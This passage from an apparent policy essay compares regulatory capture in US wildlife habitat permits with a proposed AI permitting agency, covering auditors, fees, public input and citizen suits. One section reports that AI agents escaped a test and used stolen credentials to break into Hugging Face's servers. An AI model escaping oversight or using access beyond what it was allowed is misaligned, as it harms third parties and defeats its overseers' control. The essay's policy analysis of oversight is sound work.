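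Camacho acknowledges that the extent of capture may be difficult to establish empirically. The main argument is that private bargaining creates opportunities for capture that the original ban did not, because officials could not negotiate over the ban. This is true of approvals, but landowners could still hope that officials would not enforce the ban, and often officials didn't.

The evidence meets Carpenter and Moss's standard only in part. The Act gives a reasonable account of the public interest, and the agencies approved many plans without the information needed to tell whether the plans served it. There is much less evidence that applicants deliberately caused this. In the Natomas case, the Service gave way to pressure from an applicant, dropping its request for a funding guarantee after the city refused. But officials may have thought a plan with weak funding was better than none.

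### The courts as a check

By 2006 the agencies had approved more than 460 plans. Camacho found only seven reported court opinions on whether an approval was lawful, and the agencies lost in four of them.

Two of the losses concerned the Alabama beach mouse, an endangered animal that lives in coastal dunes. In 1998 a federal judge struck down permits for two housing developments because the Fish and Wildlife Service had ignored the opinions of experts. In 2002 the same court again blocked permission to take the mouse. The Service had the experts' opinions in the first case, so a lack of information does not explain its decision, but the ruling does not show why it ignored them. Developers may have pressured the Service, its managers may have wanted more permits, or officials may have disagreed with the experts and failed to explain why.

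The agencies also lost the first Natomas case and the squirrel case of 2002. In the squirrel case, the Service had withheld a map showing where the mitigation would take place. The judges said public notice must not become a "bureaucratic game of hide and seek".

Camacho's count leaves out the 1985 San Bruno ruling, which the Service won, so the agencies lost at most half of their cases. We can't infer from either figure what share of all approvals were unlawful, because opponents can afford to challenge only a few plans and will probably choose the weakest. Even if only 5% of the 460 plans were unlawful, those 23 plans would be more than enough to account for every case the agencies lost.

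Courts are also a limited check on capture, because judges usually ask whether the agency has explained its decision, not whose interests it served. In 2002 a Texas court upheld a permit because there was no evidence that more mitigation was practicable, a standard an agency can meet by collecting little evidence. The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarize, still considers judicial review an important defence. Judges with lifetime tenure are harder to influence than regulators, and they must hear weak parties as well as strong ones. But they can act only after the agency has decided, and only if someone with the right to sue does.

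### Evidence that fits capture badly

Some of the wildlife record is evidence against capture. The analysis in the plans improved between 1995 and 1997, when the agencies were trying hardest to attract applicants. An agency controlled by developers would have had little reason to demand more analysis from them. At the Kawailoa wind farm, the agencies switched to a more cautious count of dead bats, which brought the company to its limit sooner.

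Some applicants also chose to negotiate in the open, with encouraging results. In one study cited by Camacho, 94% of Fish and Wildlife Service officials reported that public participation had improved the information available for plans. In another, 75% of participants said working together on a plan had improved their later relationships. Plans with more participation had wider support, and both participants and outsiders thought they were better. As described earlier, Kareiva's team also found that plans tended to be better when the applicant had consulted experts.

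This evidence is mostly people's opinions of plans, not counts of surviving animals. The applicants that opened their negotiations were also unusual. In the Michigan study, 88% of the plans with low participation covered only private land, while 89% of those with high participation involved public land. A county answers to voters and may also have more reason to write a good plan, so openness may not have caused all of the improvement. The evidence does show that a plan can survive negotiation in public. *Lessons From Areawide, Multiagency Habitat Conservation Plans in California* (Camacho, Taylor and Kelly, 2016) credits later plans for whole regions with introducing the possibility of a more collaborative approach.

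The economic study described earlier also found that species with plans tended to do better. If that is right, any capture is probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The programme gives applicants more influence than anyone else, but political encouragement and a lack of staff and data could explain much of the leniency. Capture is plausible in particular cases but unproven for the programme as a whole.

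### Why an AI agency could be easier to capture

Wildlife agencies deal with hundreds of applicants, most of whom they see only once. An AI agency might deal with fewer than ten frontier developers, and the same officials would negotiate with the same companies every few months. The officials could easily come to share the companies' assumptions, for example that any delay mainly helps foreign competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture if the companies deliberately encourage it for their own benefit and at the public's expense. It would be hard to detect, because officials who had adopted a company's view would sincerely believe they were serving the public.

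One advantage of having few applicants is that each developer will watch for signs that the agency is treating a rival more leniently. If Fernhill got a generous fraud allowance, its competitors would complain. But giving them equally generous allowances would satisfy them as well as cutting Fernhill's would, so rivalry protects against favouritism better than against general leniency.

The developers would also know more than the agency. A biologist can look for dead bats at a wind farm, but an official can learn how Wren behaves in use only from Fernhill's records. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter also summarize, argues that even regulators who are trying to serve the public may have to rely on companies for information when the industry is complex. Relying on them can still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. McCarty recommends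 giving officials training and careers that depend less on the industry. That would be expensive for AI because developers pay so well.

Companies also draft legislation, as Anthropic did with its leaked bill. Drafting a bill is not capture in itself, because legislators can reject or rewrite it. The wildlife permit also began with a deal that landowners helped negotiate, although their opponents were present. If a company presses for terms that favour it over the legislators' own stated aims, and the legislators accept them, that is evidence of capture.

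Auditors may be the weakest point in the system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own auditors, though the government would license them. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer, Fernhill, and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If an honest report would lose it the contract, the auditor would give up $5 million by writing one. A lenient report with a 10% chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $20 million would cost it only $2 million on average. Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but the system should not depend on that.

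### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much outside scrutiny can depend on a company's own staff. In July, the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

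On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

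Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

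The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs to protect confidential information and may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel case. But if the researchers' account is correct, employees who helped an outside evaluator lost their jobs partly because of how they helped.

METR is not a regulator and no public agency was involved, so the dispute was not regulatory capture. But an agency that issues permits, or its auditors, would need candid answers from the same kind of employee. A statute could protect staff who give either of them information through an official channel, even if the company considers it confidential, while still letting the company punish leaks to competitors or the press. Both sides would know the rule in advance, and a court could decide whether someone had broken it.

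The three researchers' careers also show how small the field is. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied AI misalignment. People often worry that such moves make regulators and evaluators too friendly to companies. Both men later publicly criticized their employer, so a ban on moving between government and industry might exclude some people who would do the job well.

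### Remedies

The agency could choose the auditors itself. If it assigned an auditor to Fernhill by lot for a fixed two-year term, the auditor could not lose the contract by writing an honest report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

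This is strong evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, but the experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how well random assignment would work alone. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to recheck than an estimate of how many people Wren helped to defraud. An AI agency should still recheck some audits, for example by having a second auditor examine the same sample of Fernhill's records. It would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to developers, since the hope of a consulting contract could restore the old incentive.

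A common fund would pay the auditors without making any of them dependent on one developer. It could also pay the agency's inspectors, but if the money came from permit fees, the agency would lose revenue whenever it refused to renew a permit. Under the fee suggested earlier, 20 permits at $1.2 million a year would pay for 80 inspectors. If one company held five of those permits, refusing to renew them would cost the agency $6 million a year, or the salaries of 20 inspectors. The agency would have fewer models to inspect, but the loss could still make its managers reluctant to refuse. Congress could avoid this problem by charging every large developer according to its revenue, whether or not the agency approved its models.

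Developers could still lobby together for a smaller fund. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and it negotiates with the industry every five years over the fees and its own performance targets. An AI statute could instead set a minimum fee that rises with inflation, so the agency would not have to bargain with developers for its budget.

Early public access would help with problems that auditors cannot fix, because auditors only check terms the agency has already accepted. The Michigan researchers found that public participation had begun early in every case where it substantially changed a plan. Fernhill could publish its declared harms and alternatives when it first approached the agency, leaving out details that would help criminals. A charity for fraud victims might then ask why Fernhill had not considered limits on messages from new accounts.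 Fernhill could add those limits much more easily before it had settled the other terms and told customers the release date.

Publishing permit applications need not delay approval, because the public could have 30 days to comment while the agency ran its own tests. It would reveal some of the company's business plans, and competitors would learn something about Wren, but they would have to publish the same information about their own models. A greater difficulty is that fraud victims are scattered and few would read a permit application, whereas rivals and trade associations would read it closely. The agency could pay an independent advocate to represent people who might be harmed, and appoint one of its own officials to argue against each approval. Moss and Carpenter list consumer representatives and official "devil's advocates" among the defences against capture.

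None of this helps much if political leaders tell the agency to stop enforcing the law. Citizen suits, in which private people or groups ask a court to enforce it, are the only one of the four remedies that does not need the agency's cooperation. Thomas (1999), in *Habitat Conservation Plans*, explains that these suits gave the ban on take much of its force, because the Fish and Wildlife Service had too few staff to monitor landowners while environmental groups were ready to sue. Outsiders had less power once a developer had a permit, because the agencies' model agreement excluded them from enforcing the plan's terms. An AI statute should let outsiders enforce the permit as well as the ban.

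Lawsuits can be too slow for AI. The first Natomas ruling came more than two years after the Service approved the permit, and a two-year permit for Wren would have expired by then. American federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult for fraud victims who don't know that Wren was involved. Rival developers could more easily show lost business, and might sue mainly to delay a competitor.

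Narrow legal claims with short deadlines would reduce these problems. The law could require the agency to publish the evidence for each decision, and could let outsiders sue over a missing report, a broken permit condition or the agency's failure to make a required finding. A judge could decide most of these claims without estimating how many people Wren had harmed.
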